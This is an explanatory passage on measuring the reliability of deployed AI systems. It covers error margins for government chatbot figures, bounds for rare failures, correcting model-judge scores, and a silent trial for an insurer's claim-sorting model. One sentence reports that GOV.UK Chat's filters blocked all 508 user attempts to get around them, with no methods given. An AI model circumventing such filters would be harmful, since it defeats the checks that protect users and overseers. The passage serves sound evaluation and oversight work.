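The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of surveyed app users found GOV.UK Chat useful. It analysed 45 survey responses in the app study, and 33 out of 45 is 73%. If the figure is based on those responses, the same calculation gives a margin of about 13 points. The Government Digital Service doesn't state how many answers its 90% accuracy figure is based on. If it used the answers it reviewed to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app study, the margin is less than 2 points.

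A test sample can also include too few cases from each group. The New Zealand Government's *Humanising the machine* describes automated tests of a government chatbot with 104 questions from 15 agencies, or about seven per agency. If the chatbot answered all seven of one agency's questions correctly, its true failure rate on that agency's questions could still be as high as 35%.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is

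$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If a test of 300 cases finds no failures, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ cases with no failures, the limit is about $3/n$. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Detecting very rare failures requires very large tests. A guest article by Guardrails AI in the pilot's main report states that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

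GOV.UK Chat's filters stopped all 508 attempts that users made to get around them. If future attempts were like those 508, their success rate would probably be below 0.6%. But attackers learn new methods, so future attempts may be quite different.

All these calculations are valid only if the cases are a fair sample of the intended use. Choosing 400 claims at random from last month's messages meets this condition for last month. The condition fails if staff invent the claims or select messages that were easy to label, and the margin of error doesn't account for either problem.

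### When a language model marks the answers

Software can check the insurer's claim sorting by comparing the queue the model chose for each claim with the one staff chose, so no language model is needed to judge it. Letters that explain refused claims are harder to check, because two good letters may use different words and a clerk would need several minutes for each one. A second language model could grade thousands of them at little cost.

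Such a judge can be wrong for the same reasons as the model it checks. It may lack information about a clause the insurer changed last month, and so pass a clear, polite letter that cites the old rule. A vague instruction can also change what the judge measures. The pilot's report gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the insurer's policy never mentions beehives, a letter saying the policy excludes them would fail the first test but might pass the second.

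Deployers and testers in the sandbox reached different conclusions about model judges. The AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* reports that automated scores were less reliable for emotionally or clinically complex replies. The foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* says model judges analyse more consistently than people, who get tired. Both can be true, because a judge can consistently make the same mistake. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of changes before its judges matched the criteria it had agreed with the airport.

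Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a judge's score using a smaller set of answers that people have also marked. The set provides two numbers: the share of good answers that the judge passes, $q_1$, and the share of bad answers that it rejects, $q_0$. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of all the answers, the corrected accuracy is

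$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The formula works when the judge is better than chance, meaning that $q_0 + q_1$ is greater than 1. Suppose the insurer's judge passes 90% of good letters and rejects 70% of bad ones. If 90% of the English letters are good, the judge passes 84% of them. If only 60% of the Swahili letters are good, it passes 66%. The true gap is 30 points, but the judge's scores show a gap of only 18. The correction recovers the true figures, since

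$$\frac{0.66 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.60.$$

An imperfect judge can therefore hide part of the drop in quality that a deployer is looking for. The problem is worse if the judge is also less accurate in the new conditions. Suppose 60% of the Swahili letters are good, and the judge still passes 90% of the good ones but rejects only 40% of the bad ones. It then passes 78% of all the Swahili letters, and correcting that figure with the judge's English error rates gives an estimate that 80% are good, far above the true share.

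Lee and colleagues report that their estimate, unlike those from some other methods, remains unbiased under a shift between the marked set and the test set. The formula shows that the share of good letters can change, but the judge must pass good letters and reject bad ones at the same rates in both sets. The insurer can check those rates for Swahili only by having someone mark Swahili letters.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose clerks mark 200 randomly chosen Swahili letters, 120 of them good, and the judge marks another 1,000. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the margin of error is about 10 points with the judge that passes 90% of good letters and rejects 70% of bad ones. The clerks' 200 marks alone would give a margin of about 7 points, so the insurer would do better to ignore this judge. With a judge that is right on 95% of both good and bad letters, the margin falls to about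 5 points. The insurer needs the clerks' marks to find out whether a model judge is accurate enough to be worth using for this purpose.

### A silent trial for the insurer

In a *silent trial*, a deployer runs a model on real cases without acting on its answers. The insurer could send every incoming claim to the model for four weeks while its clerks sorted the same claims as usual, without seeing the model's choices. The model's mistakes would not affect farmers, and the insurer would pay only for the messages.

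If 1,000 claims arrive each week and a fifth are in Swahili, a random sample of 400 would include only about 80 Swahili claims. The insurer could instead choose 200 at random from each language. Two experienced clerks would sort each sampled claim separately, and a manager would settle any disagreements. Suppose the model is right on 92% of the English claims, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and 75% of the Swahili ones, with a margin of about 6. Weighting each language by its share of all claims gives an overall accuracy of 88.6%, with a margin of about 3 points. Checking only the claims on which the model and the clerks disagreed would be quicker, but it would miss the cases where both were wrong.

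The insurer should decide before the trial what result would be good enough. The clerks' ordinary decisions are a useful comparison, since clerks also make mistakes. If the clerks are right on 90% of claims in each language, the insurer might let the model sort English claims and keep clerks on the Swahili ones.

The insurer needs a stricter limit on errors among claims the model would pay immediately, because it may never learn that it has paid a false one. If the model sends 400 claims a week to "pay now", even a 1% error rate means four wrong payments a week. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, an assessor would have to make about 300 visits without finding a false claim. Sixty such visits would only show that the rate is below about 5%. The insurer would need fewer visits if it set a low maximum for automatic payments, because each mistake would cost less.

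A silent trial can't show how clerks and farmers will respond to the model. The insurer could follow it with a limited launch in one district, where clerks see the model's suggestions and the insurer measures their final decisions.

After launch, a clerk could sort 50 randomly chosen claims each week without seeing the model's answers. If the model was right on 90% of 400 claims in the trial and on 80% of the first 50 afterwards, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. If accuracy was still 80% after four weeks and 200 claims, the difference would be about 3.1 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real decline.

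Resaro also recommends labelling some real inputs that differ as much as possible from the data used before launch. The insurer could use its embedding gate to select these, which would help it find new kinds of failure sooner. It should keep their results separate from those of the random sample. Otherwise, a week with many unusual claims in the combined sample could look like a fall in the model's overall accuracy.
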